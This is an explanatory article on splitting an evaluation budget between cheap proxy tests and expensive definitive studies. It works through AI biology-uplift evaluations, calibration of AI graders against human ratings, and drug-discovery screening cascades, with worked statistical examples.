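# Splitting an evaluation budget between cheap proxy tests and expensive definitive studies

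## What proxies and definitive studies are, and what decides the split between them

Evaluators of AI models, medicines, chemicals and engineering designs often have two ways of measuring the same thing. They can repeat a cheap test many times for a rough answer, or run one of the very few expensive studies they can afford for a better one. Engineers, statisticians and drug developers have long worked on how to divide a fixed budget between the two, and people who test AI models for dangerous abilities now face the same problem.

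Suppose a team has $2 million to find out how much a new AI model would help an untrained person do laboratory biology. The team could run automated tests such as Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions from many disciplines. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026) put the cost of one run on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at about $2,200, so the budget would cover about 900 runs. The team could instead put people in a laboratory, some with the model and some without, and compare how many in each group succeed. Such a study costs millions of dollars if it has enough participants to give a clear answer, according to SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy*, so the team could buy one at most.

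The automated test is a *proxy evaluation*, or proxy, which is a cheap test whose result stands in for the quantity one wants to know. That quantity is the *target*, here how much the model helps a novice at a real laboratory bench. A *definitive study* is the expensive study that measures the target most directly. For example, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience to work on five tasks over eight weeks with or without access to leading AI models. *Fidelity* is how closely a source of measurements matches the target, so the proxy has low fidelity and the definitive study has high fidelity. The *cost ratio*, *w*, is the cost of one proxy measurement divided by the cost of one definitive measurement. For the team above, it is $2,200 divided by $2 million, or about 0.001.

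A definitive study can still give an imprecise answer. The pilot in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) watched people carry out a real procedure but had too little statistical power for a significant result. Whether a study counts as definitive also depends on the decision it informs. Peherstorfer, Willcox and Gunzburger (2018), in *Survey of Multifidelity Methods in Uncertainty Propagation, Inference, and Optimization*, define a high-fidelity model as one accurate enough for the current task. Similarly, a trial with novices may be definitive for whether AI helps novices, but only a proxy for whether it helps trained biologists. Their survey concerns computer simulations, but they note that many of the methods could extend to experiments and expert opinion. They also explain why a low-fidelity model should not simply replace the high-fidelity one.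 Doing so saves resources but usually leaves the quality of the final answer unknown.

### Three tasks for the same two sources

The best way to combine proxies and definitive studies depends on what the answer is for. Sometimes the evaluator wants one number, such as the average mark that human raters would give a chatbot, and even a badly flawed proxy can help estimate it. *Enabling risk and reliability analysis in next-generation computational tools via multifidelity methods* (Chaudhuri and Willcox, 2026) describes estimates that start from a small sample of expensive results and add a correction computed from many cheap ones. The correction is zero on average, so errors in the cheap model do not bias the estimate. If the cheap results rise and fall with the expensive ones, the correction makes the estimate less noisy.

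A proxy can be less accurate when the goal is only to pick the best of many candidates. A chemist with a thousand molecules needs to know which is best, so a cheap measurement can be far off on the value of every molecule as long as it ranks them roughly correctly. *Adaptive multi-fidelity optimization with fast learning rates* (2026) explicitly allows cheap approximations to have any amount of bias if they roughly preserve the ordering.

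Other decisions depend on a threshold, such as whether a structure fails under load or whether an AI model has reached the level at which its developer promised extra safeguards. Many cases lie far from the threshold, and a cheap model may settle those, leaving the expensive one for the doubtful cases near it. For estimates of how often failures occur, Chaudhuri and Willcox say the two models need to agree on which cases pass and which fail, and a high correlation between their raw scores does not guarantee that. The two possible mistakes can also differ enormously in the harm they do. SecureBio argues that, for biological weapons, wrongly clearing an AI model is much worse than wrongly flagging one.

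### Separating correlation from bias

A straight line is enough to show most of what can go wrong with a proxy:

target = *a* + *b* × proxy + error

Here *a* is a constant offset, *b* converts points on the proxy into points on the target, and the error is whatever remains for a particular item after that conversion. The correlation between proxy and target, ρ, runs from −1 to 1 and measures how tightly the items cluster around the line. It doesn't show the line's height, and it shows only whether the slope is positive or negative. *Statistical methods for assessing agreement between two methods of clinical measurement* (Bland and Altman, 1986) gives the example of skinfold calipers, which measure two thicknesses of fat at once. The full reading correlates perfectly with half the reading, even though it is twice as large.

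*Proxy bias* is the systematic error of the proxy. It can be a constant offset, an error that varies from case to case, or an error that changes over time, and the remedies differ. In an example with five imaginary AI models, the proxy is a benchmark score in percent, and the target is the percentage of novices who finish a laboratory task with the model's help.

| Model | Proxy score | Target if the proxy has only an offset | Target if the error also varies by case |
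|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 50 | 44 |
| B | 62 | 42 | 51 |
| C | 55 | 35 | 37 |
| D | 48 | 28 | 22 |
| E | 40 | 20 | 21 |

With only an offset, *a* is −20 and *b* is 1. The benchmark then ranks the models perfectly, so it is enough for choosing the best one. But suppose the developer has promised extra safeguards for any model with which at least 45 percent of novices succeed. Raw benchmark scores put A, B, C and D over that threshold, although only A should be. A single *paired measurement*, meaning one item measured with both the proxy and the definitive study, is enough to correct this. C scores 55 on the benchmark and 35 in the laboratory, so subtracting 20 from every benchmark score puts all five models on the correct side of the threshold.

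The offset leaves the ranking unchanged only when all the scores come from the same source. If the team has a laboratory result of 50 for A but only a benchmark score of 62 for B, B looks better even though its true figure is 42.

AI graders can also show this kind of offset. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three graders ranked three settings in the same order on every criterion, but the strictest gave scores of 3.2 to 4.0 for conciseness while the most lenient gave 4.4 to 4.9. Their shared order was weak evidence about the target, however, because even the grader that best tracked the human ranking had a correlation of only 0.33 with it.

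Real measurements are noisy, so one pair is rarely enough. Bland and Altman compared two meters that measure how fast a person can breathe out, using 17 people. The average difference between the meters was −2.1 litres per minute, but the individual differences had a standard deviation of 38.8. The uncertainty of the estimated offset is that standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of pairs, which gave a 95 percent interval from −22.0 to 17.8. A few pairs are therefore enough only when the offset is large relative to the scatter. If *b* may differ from 1, the pairs also need to cover a wide range of scores, because the slope can't be separated from the offset when all the scores are close together.

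The last column of the table is harder to deal with because the offset is still 20 on average, but each model also has its own error, such as −6 points for A and +9 for B. Subtracting 20 gives predictions of 50 for A and 42 for B, but the true values are 44 and 51. The developer would add unnecessary safeguards to A and miss B, which needs them. The predictions also rank A above B, although B is the more helpful model.

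Running the benchmark more times reduces chance noise but not case-by-case errors. If those errors have a standard deviation of 6 points and a single run adds chance noise of 8 points, the total is 10 points after one run, 6.3 after averaging sixteen runs and 6.05 after averaging a hundred.

Repeated readings would not remove all the disagreement between the breathing meters either. When Bland and Altman averaged two readings from each meter, the scatter of the differences fell only from 38.8 to 33.2 litres per minute. Their figures for repeated readings imply that about 28 litres per minute would remain however many readings were averaged, because the meters respond differently to different people.

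Definitive measurements can reduce case-by-case error if similar items have similar errors. The usual method, described in *On Some Tunable Multi-fidelity Bayesian Optimization Frameworks* (2025), multiplies the proxy's output by a scale factor, then adds a correction that varies across candidates. It learns this correction from candidates that have both proxy and definitive results. (The paper's ρ is the scale factor, *b* in the equation above, and not a correlation.) Where errors follow no pattern, the only way to reduce them is to measure the doubtful items definitively.

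A correction that once worked stops working if the proxy's errors change over time. SecureBio lists several ways this can happen to AI benchmarks. Answers leak into training data and inflate the scores of later models. Developers who benefit from a particular result may learn to produce it even when the underlying ability no longer matches the score. Models can also reach the top of the scale, after which their scores stop rising even if the target keeps rising. An offset estimated on last year's models may therefore be wrong for this year's, and only new pairs of proxy and definitive results would reveal the error.

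### Why a high correlation can vanish among the best candidates

In the last column of the table, the correlation between proxy and target is 0.88 across all five models. Among the top three it is 0.47, and the top two are in the wrong order. Both calculations use the same benchmark and differ only in which models they include.

The linear model explains why. If the errors are unrelated to the proxy scores, then

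ρ² = *b*² Var(proxy) / [*b*² Var(proxy) + Var(error)]

where Var stands for variance, the square of the standard deviation. Correlation thus compares the spread of the items with the size of the errors. With *b* equal to 1 and errors of 6 points, items whose proxy scores have a standard deviation of 18 points give a ρ of 0.95. Keep only items within a narrow band, with a standard deviation of 3 points, and ρ drops to 0.45. The National Research Council's *Performance Assessment for the Workplace, Volume II* (1991) illustrates the effect with 5,000 cases and a correlation of 0.60: selecting cases by their score on the predictor changes the correlation but leaves the fitted line where it was. So *a* and *b* can carry over from a broad group to a select one, provided the relation really is linear, while ρ cannot.

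A measurement can have a small average error and still correlate poorly with the reference. Ramírez, Toro and colleagues (2026), in *Development and validation of an integrated wearable system for continuous cardiorespiratory monitoring*, tested a cheap wristband against hospital equipment on healthy young volunteers. For resting heart rate, which varied widely between people, the correlation was 0.98. For blood oxygen it was only 0.35, although the average error was just 1.64 percent. The researchers attribute the low correlation to the narrow range of true oxygen levels, 94 to 100 percent, rather than to the instrument. This somewhat understates the wristband's own error. Its readings differed from the reference with a standard deviation of 2.58 percentage points, while the true values varied by only 1.35, so guessing the average for everyone would have been more accurate. The wristband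 could not reliably rank these volunteers by blood oxygen. The study could not show whether it would detect a dangerously low level, because no volunteer had one.

AI benchmarks show the same pattern. Across models of very mixed ability, Epoch AI, which tracks model performance, finds a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different ones. *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?* (Perlitz, Gera and colleagues, 2024) analysed more than 50 benchmarks and found that they agreed less about models of adjacent rank than about randomly chosen ones, and almost never had the same top three. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) notes that adding systems of varied quality to a comparison can raise the correlation even if the proxy cannot tell the leading systems apart.

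The difficulty persists with newer models. *Balance of Benchmarks* (2026) compared pairs of models that both scored at least 95 percent on mathematics problems and differed by one correct answer. A second batch of responses reversed the order in 8 of 32 comparisons. With scores this close, the benchmark could not reliably reproduce its own ranking, so it could not be relied on to predict the ranking from another evaluation.

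### Cost ratio, correlation and bias

Dividing a budget requires three facts about the proxy: its cost ratio, its correlation with the target among the items under consideration, and its bias. A low cost ratio is a reason to run more proxy tests, but only to the extent that the correlation makes them informative. How much bias matters depends on the task, as the threshold example showed.

The cost ratio *w* depends on how many models share the cost of developing the benchmark, which SecureBio estimates at tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars. If building a benchmark costs $200,000 and each run costs $2,200, testing one model costs about a tenth as much as a $2 million trial. Testing fifty models lowers the cost per model to $6,200 and *w* to about 0.003.

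Correlation is harder to estimate because every pair requires a definitive measurement. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) compared fifteen models and gives a standard error of about 0.27 for a rank correlation whose true value is near zero. Fifteen models are therefore only enough to distinguish strong agreement from none. Perlitz and colleagues advise using at least ten models. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) used nine and could not determine from the rankings alone whether AI graders differed from human votes systematically or at random.

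A proxy's measured agreement with real results also depends on which real cases are included. *RehearsalBench* (2026) tests how well AI models predict the effects of changes inside companies. Its ranking of twelve models correlated at 0.92 with their ranking on real changes, but the correlation fell to 0.73 when two changes at US banks were left out.

Evaluators therefore have to spend part of the budget for definitive studies on learning how well the cheap test predicts their results. When the definitive measurement is a human rating, evaluators can collect hundreds of pairs of proxy and definitive results. If each AI model needed its own $2 million laboratory trial, fifteen pairs would cost $30 million.

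## Estimating one score with an AI grader and human raters

Chatbot developers often want to know the average score that human raters would give a model's answers. They can pay people to rate the answers, or have another AI model grade them for a small fraction of the price. The human rating is the definitive measurement, and the AI grader, which researchers often call an "LLM judge", is the proxy.

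The earlier examples compared whole models, but the items in this section are single answers from one model, so ρ is the correlation between the grader's marks and the human marks across answers. A grader can have a low ρ here and still rank models well, because many of its errors on single answers average out.

### Correcting the grader's average

The standard method has three steps:

1. The AI grader marks a large number of answers, *N*.
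2. People rate a random subset of *n* of those answers.
3. The evaluator works out the average gap between human and AI marks on the subset, and adds it to the grader's average for all the answers.

Suppose the grader scores 3,000 answers on a scale from 0 to 1, and the average is 0.70. People rate 150 of these answers, and their average score is 0.61, while the grader's average for the same 150 is 0.72. The human average is 0.11 lower, so we subtract 0.11 from 0.70 to get a corrected estimate of 0.59.

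It may seem odd that the estimate is below 0.61, since the 150 ratings are the only human evidence. But the grader gave the subset 0.72 and the full set 0.70, which suggests that the subset happened to contain slightly better answers than the rest. The human average for the subset is then probably a little too high as well. A rearrangement of the same sum makes this easier to see:

estimate = human average on subset + λ × (grader's average on all answers − grader's average on subset)

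With λ equal to 1, this is 0.61 + (0.70 − 0.72), or 0.59 again. The difference in brackets is zero on average because the subset is random, so even a poor grader does not bias the estimate. The correction that Chaudhuri and Willcox describe is also zero on average.

Statisticians call the grader's mark a *control variate*, meaning a quantity that is correlated with the one being estimated and whose average they know or can learn cheaply. Engineers who combine simulations use the same idea in *multifidelity Monte Carlo*, which adds a rule for how often to run each simulation. When the cheap source is a machine-learning model, the method is usually called *prediction-powered inference*. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) describe the version for AI graders in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*. They also note that an essentially equivalent method, tried in 2018 on the automatic text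 metrics of the time, made human labels only about 10 percent more efficient.

If the grader's marks are mostly noise, a λ of 1 adds that noise to the estimate. The best λ is the slope of the straight line that predicts human marks from the grader's marks (*b* in the equation of the previous section), which is close to zero for a useless grader. With the best λ,

variance of the estimate = σ² × [(1 − ρ²)/*n* + ρ²/*N*]

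where σ² is the variance of the human marks across answers. The grader can predict a share ρ² of that variance, and this share averages out over all *N* answers. The remaining 1 − ρ² averages out only over the *n* answers that people rated.

### What a grader is worth at a given price

Let one human rating be the unit of cost. A budget *B* then has to cover *n* + *wN*. Minimising the variance under that constraint gives the best number of graded answers per human rating,

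*N*/*n* = ρ / √(*w*(1 − ρ²))

and putting this back into the variance gives

(σ²/*B*) × (√(1 − ρ²) + ρ√*w*)²

An evaluator who spends the whole budget on human raters gets a variance of σ²/*B*, so the squared term is the variance relative to human-only rating at equal cost. This term is the one-proxy case of a general formula in the survey by Peherstorfer and colleagues.

| Cost ratio *w* | Correlation ρ | Graded answers per human rating | Share of budget spent on the grader | Variance relative to human-only rating |
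|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 5.8 | 5% | 0.84 |
| 0.01 | 0.9 | 20.6 | 17% | 0.28 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 15% | 1.05 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 6.5 | 40% | 0.52 |

A relative variance of 0.28 means that an evaluator using only human raters would need 3.6 times the budget to get an equally precise estimate. With ρ at 0.5 and a grader that costs a tenth as much as a human rater, the evaluator would get a slightly more precise estimate without the grader.

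The break-even point comes from asking when √(1 − ρ²) + ρ√*w* is less than 1. Moving ρ√*w* to the other side, squaring and simplifying leaves ρ(1 + *w*) > 2√*w*, so the grader pays only if

ρ² > 4*w*/(1 + *w*)²

The correlation ρ has to exceed 0.20 for a cost ratio of 0.01, and 0.57 for a cost ratio of 0.1. Even a free grader leaves a relative variance of 1 − ρ², which is 0.75 when ρ is 0.5. So once the grader is cheap, improving the correlation reduces the variance much more than cutting the price further.

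The evaluator has to estimate ρ before using any of these formulas. *Recursive rounding of sample size estimation for multi-fidelity Monte Carlo* (Liang, 2026) assumes a pilot study for this purpose. With 200 pairs and a correlation near 0.5, the standard error of the estimate is about 0.05, which is accurate enough. Even a bad guess increases the variance only modestly. If ρ is 0.5 but the evaluator plans for 0.9 at a cost ratio of 0.01, the relative variance is 0.92 instead of 0.84. Liang shows that, at the optimum, the last dollar spent on each source reduces the variance by the same amount, so moving a few dollars between them changes little. Liang focuses on very small budgets, where rounding can waste money or leave the expensive source with no measurements.

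An experiment with a weak grader agrees well with the formula. In *The RAT*, von Däniken, Saaro and colleagues (2026) tested systems that look up documents and then answer questions from them. One system answered about 30 percent of the questions correctly. The grader, OpenAI's small model GPT-4o mini, passed 88 percent of that system's correct answers but also 43 percent of its wrong ones, so it put the success rate at 57 percent. The researchers added 5,000 AI-graded answers to 200 human-labelled ones and used a statistical model to correct for the grader's errors. The 95 percent interval for the success rate narrowed by only about 8 percent, from 12.5 to 11.5 percentage points, and the average error hardly changed.

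Those error rates imply a ρ of about 0.42, and the variance formula then predicts an interval about 9 percent narrower. More AI marks would not have helped, since even an unlimited number gives only about 9 percent. At that correlation, the grader saves money only if each AI mark costs less than about a twentieth of a human rating.

An evaluator can also use several graders. Suppose a good one has a ρ of 0.9 and a cost ratio of 0.1, and a very cheap one has a ρ of 0.7 and a cost ratio of 0.001. Each paired separately with human raters, they give relative variances of 0.52 and 0.54. Using both together gives 0.41, according to the general formula of Peherstorfer and colleagues. The cheap grader scores a very large number of answers, the good grader scores fewer to correct the cheap one, and people score fewer still to correct the good one.

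The answer changes if every grader is already unbiased and their errors are independent, as *Instance-Optimal Estimation with Multiple LLM Judges on a Budget* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) assumes. Mixing graders then brings no benefit, and all the money for each answer should go to the grader with the lowest product of cost and variance. For example, a grader that costs three times as much as another but has a quarter of the variance is the better choice. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that AI graders are at best approximately unbiased, and only after calibration, so human ratings are still needed.

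### Choosing which answers people rate

So far the evaluator has fixed the number of human ratings in advance. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that instead decides for each answer whether to get a human rating. The AI grader marks every answer, and a random draw with probability *p* determines whether a person rates it too. If so, the evaluator subtracts the grader's mark from the person's, divides the difference by *p*, and adds the result to the grader's mark. Dividing by *p* lets the rated answers stand in for the unrated ones.

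Their Proposition 1 gives the best fixed *p*. Let *V* be the variance of the human marks and *M* the mean squared difference between the human and AI marks. Then

*p* = √(*w* × *M* / (*V* − *M*))

as long as *M* is less than *V*/(1 + *w*). If *M* is larger, people should rate every answer.

Suppose *V* is 0.25, as it is when raters say yes to half the answers and no to the other half. Let *M* be 0.10 and *w* 0.01. Then *p* is √(0.01 × 0.10/0.15), or 0.082, so people rate about 8 percent of the answers. A budget that would buy 200 human ratings alone can instead buy AI grades for about 2,180 answers and human ratings for 178 of them. This cuts the variance by about half, so the evaluator could match the precision of 200 human ratings at about half the cost.

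A constant bias does more harm here than in the three-step method. Suppose the grader in this example also scores every answer 0.3 too high. The three-step method divides by the actual number of human ratings, so the 0.3 cancels exactly. Angelopoulos and colleagues divide by *p* instead, but the number of answers drawn for human rating varies by chance. If 90 answers are drawn when the evaluator expected 80, the correction for the bias is 0.34 instead of 0.30.

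The square of the bias adds to *M*, which rises from 0.10 to 0.19. Under the best plan, people then rate 18 percent of the answers, and the saving is only 15 percent of the cost. With a bias of 0.4, *M* is 0.26 and the best plan doesn't use the grader. Subtracting the bias first restores the full saving in both cases. The paper's tuning step would not remove the bias by itself, because it only multiplies the grader's marks by a constant. In their experiments, Angelopoulos and colleagues also recalibrated the grader on labelled examples before using it.

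For a grader whose marks are already the best straight-line prediction of the human marks, *M* equals (1 − ρ²)*V*, and Proposition 1 gives the same relative variance as the earlier formula. The example corresponds to a ρ of 0.77. Proposition 1 assumes that the grader runs on every answer, even when people rate them all, so it leaves out the option of saving money by dropping the grader. At a cost ratio of 0.1 and a ρ of 0.5, people would rate 55 percent of the answers under the proposition, although human raters alone would be slightly better value.

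The paper's larger contribution is an *active* policy, under which the chance of a human rating depends on the answer, because AI graders are more reliable on some answers than on others. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the best probability is proportional to the square root of the grader's expected squared error on that answer. The probability is capped at 1, so a person always rates answers whose expected error is above a certain level.

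To continue the example, let *M* be 0.02 for an easy half of the answers and 0.18 for a hard half, which still averages 0.10. People should then rate about 4 percent of the easy answers and 11 percent of the hard ones, which lowers the relative variance from 0.50 to 0.41. Each correction is still divided by the probability that a person rates that answer, so a human rating of an easy answer counts about 27 times and one of a hard answer about 9 times. This keeps the estimate unbiased, but it magnifies the effect of overconfidence, because a bad grader error on an answer that looked easy enters the estimate with a weight of about 27 if a person rates that answer.

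Angelopoulos and colleagues tried the method on Chatbot Arena, a collection of head-to-head comparisons between chatbots, by estimating how often GPT-4 beat Claude 2.1. The expensive ratings also came from an AI model, and each was the majority verdict of ten runs of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. The cheap rater was a much smaller model trained on comparisons between other chatbots to predict such verdicts. To reach a typical error of 0.05, the active policy needed about 40 percent of the budget needed with the expensive rater alone. On a subset with only the easiest and hardest comparisons, it needed about 50 percent.

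They also tested both policies on a question-answering dataset with real human labels. Both beat human-only rating, but the active policy was barely better than a fixed *p*. The grader's estimates of its own uncertainty varied little from answer to answer, so they didn't help much in choosing which answers people should rate. In several of the tests, a policy with perfect knowledge of the grader's errors would have done much better, so the active policy is limited mainly by poor uncertainty estimates.

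An evaluator with no earlier data does not know *V*, *M* or the error on each kind of answer. In the Chatbot Arena test above, the researchers took these values from comparisons between other chatbots. Without such data, they had the expensive rater label the first 200 answers and estimated the values from those. For a win rate, 100 expensive ratings are enough for a typical error of 0.05, so the 200 starting labels cost at least twice as much as a whole study of that precision using only the expensive rater. The starting labels do count towards the final estimate, and the method consistently saved on later labels. But the starting labels are worth buying only when the evaluator wants much greater precision or will reuse the values for many models.

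### A grader no better than the model it grades

Evaluators most need help with the newest models, which may be better than any available grader. Dorner and colleagues show that an uncorrected grader can rank such models in exactly the wrong order. Suppose a test has 100 yes/no questions, the grader's answers serve as the answer key, and 80 of those answers are right. Model A gets the same 80 questions right and 5 more, for a true score of 85. Model B gets the same 80 right and 15 more, for a true score of 95. But A repeats 15 of the grader's 20 mistakes, so it matches the key on 95 questions, while B repeats only 5 and matches it on 85.

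Human labels can correct this, so the grader's value depends on how many of them it saves. For right-or-wrong marks on randomly chosen answers, Dorner and colleagues prove that no unbiased method can increase the effective number of human labels by more than a factor of 1/(1 − ρ²), even with unlimited free AI marks. The three-step method with the best λ reaches that limit.

Their main theorem is that ρ² is at most 0.5 when a grader's verdicts are right at least half the time, but no more often than the model's answers are. The evaluator then still needs at least half as many human labels as without the grader.

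Counting mistakes shows why. Suppose the model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, and the grader judges 900 of the 1,000 answers correctly. The model and the grader then each make 100 mistakes. If the grader catches 80 of the model's 100 wrong answers, it misses 20, so its other 80 mistakes must be correct answers that it marked wrong. Only half of the 160 answers it marks wrong really are wrong. That share is the same however many wrong answers it catches, and a less accurate grader marks more than one correct answer wrong for each error it catches.

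The correlation depends on that proportion. Let *P* be the share of answers marked wrong that really are wrong, and *R* the share of wrong answers that the grader catches. Let *m* be the share of all answers that are wrong and *f* the share that the grader marks wrong. Then

ρ² = [(*P* − *m*)/(1 − *m*)] × [(*R* − *f*)/(1 − *f*)]

When the correlation is positive, the second bracket cannot exceed 1 and the first cannot exceed *P*, which is at most one half. The requirement that verdicts are right at least half the time covers the case of negative correlations. In the example, ρ² is 0.34, so the grader saves about a third of the human labels. If it caught all 100 errors, it would save 44 percent.

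A grader can agree closely with human labels and not save even that much. One that passes a random 90 percent of the same 1,000 answers agrees with the correct verdict 82 percent of the time and gets the average exactly right. But because its verdicts have zero correlation with the correct ones, using it saves nothing.

Dorner and colleagues then measured correlations on two benchmarks and calculated the largest possible savings factor. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the factor was below two, often well below, unless one of the best models of 2024 graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, where experts had compared chatbot answers, the factor came close to two for some models when GPT-4 was the grader, but never reached it. Replacing right-or-wrong verdicts with the grader's probabilities raised the factor somewhat. It then slightly exceeded two for a model 5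 percent less accurate than the grader, but not for a stronger model.

The limit doesn't apply when grading is much easier than answering, or when there is plenty of data to train a specialised grader. The small grader in the Chatbot Arena test had been trained on many examples of the verdicts it had to predict, which helps explain how the active policy could save 60 percent. If a grader makes half as many mistakes as the model under test, the limit rises to a factor of four. The theorem also assumes that people rate a uniformly random subset of the questions. Dividing the questions into groups and sampling each separately could in principle do better, but in the paper's experiments the gain from using the grader still rarely exceeded a factor of two.

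Even when the theorem doesn't apply, the saving may be small. The grader that von Däniken and colleagues used gave correct verdicts about twice as often as the system gave correct answers, but its marks could replace only about 17 percent of the human labels.

### Calibrating once and reusing the result

The savings look much larger when one set of expensive labels serves several systems. In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) use a small set of labelled answers to learn a curve that converts the grader's mark and the answer's length into the expected expensive label. They then apply the curve to answers that have only the grader's mark. They include length because AI graders often favour long answers regardless of quality.

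They tested this on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena and five chatbot configurations. OpenAI's GPT-5 stood in for human raters, at 16 times the cost of the grader. With expensive labels for 5 percent of the answers, the method ranked 99 percent of pairs of configurations correctly, at a fourteenth of the cost by their calculation. It ranked 94 percent correctly on average across all the settings they tried. Calibration also corrected the 95 percent confidence intervals. Intervals computed from raw grader marks contained the true value in none of 50 repetitions, while the calibrated ones contained it about 95 percent of the time.

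The factor of 14 is consistent with simple arithmetic. For each prompt, grading one answer from each of the five configurations costs 5 units, and expensive labels for 5 percent of one configuration's answers add 0.8, for a total of 5.8. Expensive labels for every answer would cost 80, about 14 times as much. The factor therefore compares the method with labelling everything, not with a smaller sample of expensive labels that would be equally precise, so it doesn't contradict the limit of two that Dorner and colleagues found.

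Five percent was also too few labels for an accurate score. Landesberg and Narayan divide the variance into two parts, one from the limited number of graded answers and one from uncertainty about the calibration curve. At 5 percent, the curve accounted for about 90 percent of the total. They propose a "Square Root Law" for balancing the two. If the first part is *A*/*N* and the second is *C*/*n*, the best share of answers to label is

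*n*/*N* = √(*w* × *C*/*A*)

Because of the square root, making the grader 100 times cheaper reduces the best share of answers to label only tenfold. At the optimum, each part's share of the spending equals its share of the variance. For a single configuration in the test, labels took 44 percent of the spending (0.8 of every 1.8 units) but caused 90 percent of the variance. Under the square-root law, those figures imply labelling about 17 percent of answers, which would cut the variance by a quarter for the same money. Having too few labels affects ranking less, because all five configurations share the same curve and part of its error shifts their scores together.

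Sharing the curve is safe only if the grader makes the same kinds of error on every configuration. Landesberg and Narayan check this by collecting a few expensive labels for each configuration and testing whether the calibrated marks are right on average. A curve learned from the base configuration passed for three others but failed for a deliberately unhelpful one, whose calibrated marks were 0.31 too high on average. When the test fails, they advise either collecting new labels to recalibrate or not reporting a score. If testing required labels for 5 percent of every configuration's answers, the total cost would rise from 5.8 to 9 units and the saving would fall from a factor of 14 to about 9.

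## Screening cascades in drug discovery

Drug companies use a *screening cascade*, a sequence of tests ordered from cheapest to most expensive, in which only compounds that pass one test go on to the next. They do this because they have to choose individual compounds, and a mistake about one of them can mean a wasted trial or a lost medicine. An AI grader's mistakes on single answers matter less when only the average counts, because they partly cancel.

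The table shows a typical cascade. The costs are orders of magnitude, and the numbers of candidates come from different projects.

| Stage | Candidates | Rough cost per candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Computer model of how well a molecule binds to a protein | Up to 1.4 billion | Far below a dollar |
| Laboratory test at a single dose | Up to 500,000 | About a dollar |
| Dose-response test, at a range of concentrations | Hundreds to thousands | Tens to hundreds of dollars |
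| Animal tests of benefit and toxicity | Tens | Thousands to millions of dollars |
| Phase I trial, mainly for safety | 12 | Millions of dollars |
| Phase II trial, for signs of benefit | 8 | Tens of millions of dollars |
| Phase III trial, in many patients | 3 | $100 million or more |

The largest number comes from *Virtual Screening in Search for a Chemical Probe for Angiotensin-Converting Enzyme 2*, which describes a computer search for molecules that bind to the protein the COVID-19 virus uses to enter cells. The clinical numbers are the drug company Wyeth's planning targets, which Genetic Engineering & Biotechnology News reported in 2006. Wyeth expected two applications for approval, or one for every six drugs entering Phase I. A study summarised by Knowledge Portal, a website on access to medicines, put the success rate at 26 percent. Good candidates are therefore extremely rare at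 the top of the table but fairly common once trials begin.

### The value of a more accurate screen

Drug researchers use *predictive validity* to mean the correlation, across candidate drugs, between a screening test's scores and the outcome that ultimately matters. This is the ρ from earlier sections, with clinical benefit as the target.

A simple model shows what it is worth. Assume that screening scores and true values are jointly normal, meaning that each follows a bell curve and a straight line with even scatter relates the two. If we measure both in standard deviations from the average, then

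average true value of the selected group = ρ × *i*

where *i* is the group's average screening score. It depends only on the fraction selected. For the top 1 percent, the cut-off is 2.33 standard deviations and *i* is 2.67.

A screen with a ρ of 0.5 therefore selects compounds that are 1.33 standard deviations better than average, and one with a ρ of 0.6 selects compounds that are 1.60 standard deviations better. To match the stronger screen, the weaker one needs an *i* of 1.60/0.5, or 3.20, so it must keep only the top 0.18 percent. If the company wants 1,000 compounds for the next stage, it can test 100,000 with the stronger screen or about 550,000 with the weaker one. The stronger screen is the better buy at up to 5.5 times the price per compound. If the compounds themselves cost money, that limit is higher, because the weaker screen uses more of them.

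That factor is only 2.2 when the company keeps the top 10 percent, but 37 when it keeps the top 0.01 percent. The stricter cutoff takes a thousand times as much testing, yet raises *i* only from 1.75 to 3.96. The result rises in proportion to accuracy, but extra testing has less and less effect.

The benefit of raising ρ also depends on its starting value. With the top 1 percent selected, raising ρ from 0.8 to 0.9 is as useful as doing 2.8 times as much testing. Raising it from 0.1 to 0.2 is as useful as doing more than 70,000 times as much, so in practice more testing cannot make up for a nearly useless screen.

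### Scannell and Bosley's argument

Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, used the same normal model to study drug discovery as a whole. Each candidate has a screening score and a true value. They calculated what share of the selected candidates are good, meaning that their true value exceeds a threshold. In their model, a stricter screening cut-off also represents more testing, because a company that keeps one compound in a thousand has to test a thousand to find one.

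They found that, over much of the range they examined, raising ρ by 0.1 improved this share more than testing ten times as many candidates. In some cases it could offset a hundredfold difference in the number of candidates tested. They suspect that many drug researchers would regard a difference of 0.1 as experimental noise but a tenfold gain in speed as a major advance.

Adding more stages did not easily make up for weak tests. In one comparison, the top-scoring tenth of candidates passed each test, and the best tenth by true quality counted as good. A single test with a correlation of 0.9 with the target had to screen 14 candidates for each good one found. Two tests with correlations of 0.7 had to screen 33, and three with correlations of 0.6 had to screen 70. The single test also gave a higher share of good candidates among those that passed. Adding a second test can lower that share if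 it correlates closely with the first but poorly with the target, because candidates often pass both tests due to a shared error.

*Predictive validity in drug discovery* (Scannell, Bosley and colleagues, 2022) returns to the model with an example in which one candidate in 1,000 is good. If a company keeps the top-scoring candidate out of every 10,000, raising ρ from 0.4 to 0.5 doubles the share of good ones from 5 to 10 percent. With ρ still at 0.4, the company would have to test about 40 times as many candidates to get the same improvement.

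The result depends on how rare good candidates are and how selective the screen already is. The same model gives these figures for the share of selected candidates that are good:

| Good candidates in the library | Fraction selected | ρ = 0.4 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.4 with ten times the testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Top 10% | 57% | 65% | 72% |
| 0.1% | Top 1% | 1.4% | 2.3% | 2.9% |
| 0.1% | Top 0.01% | 5% | 10% | 8% |

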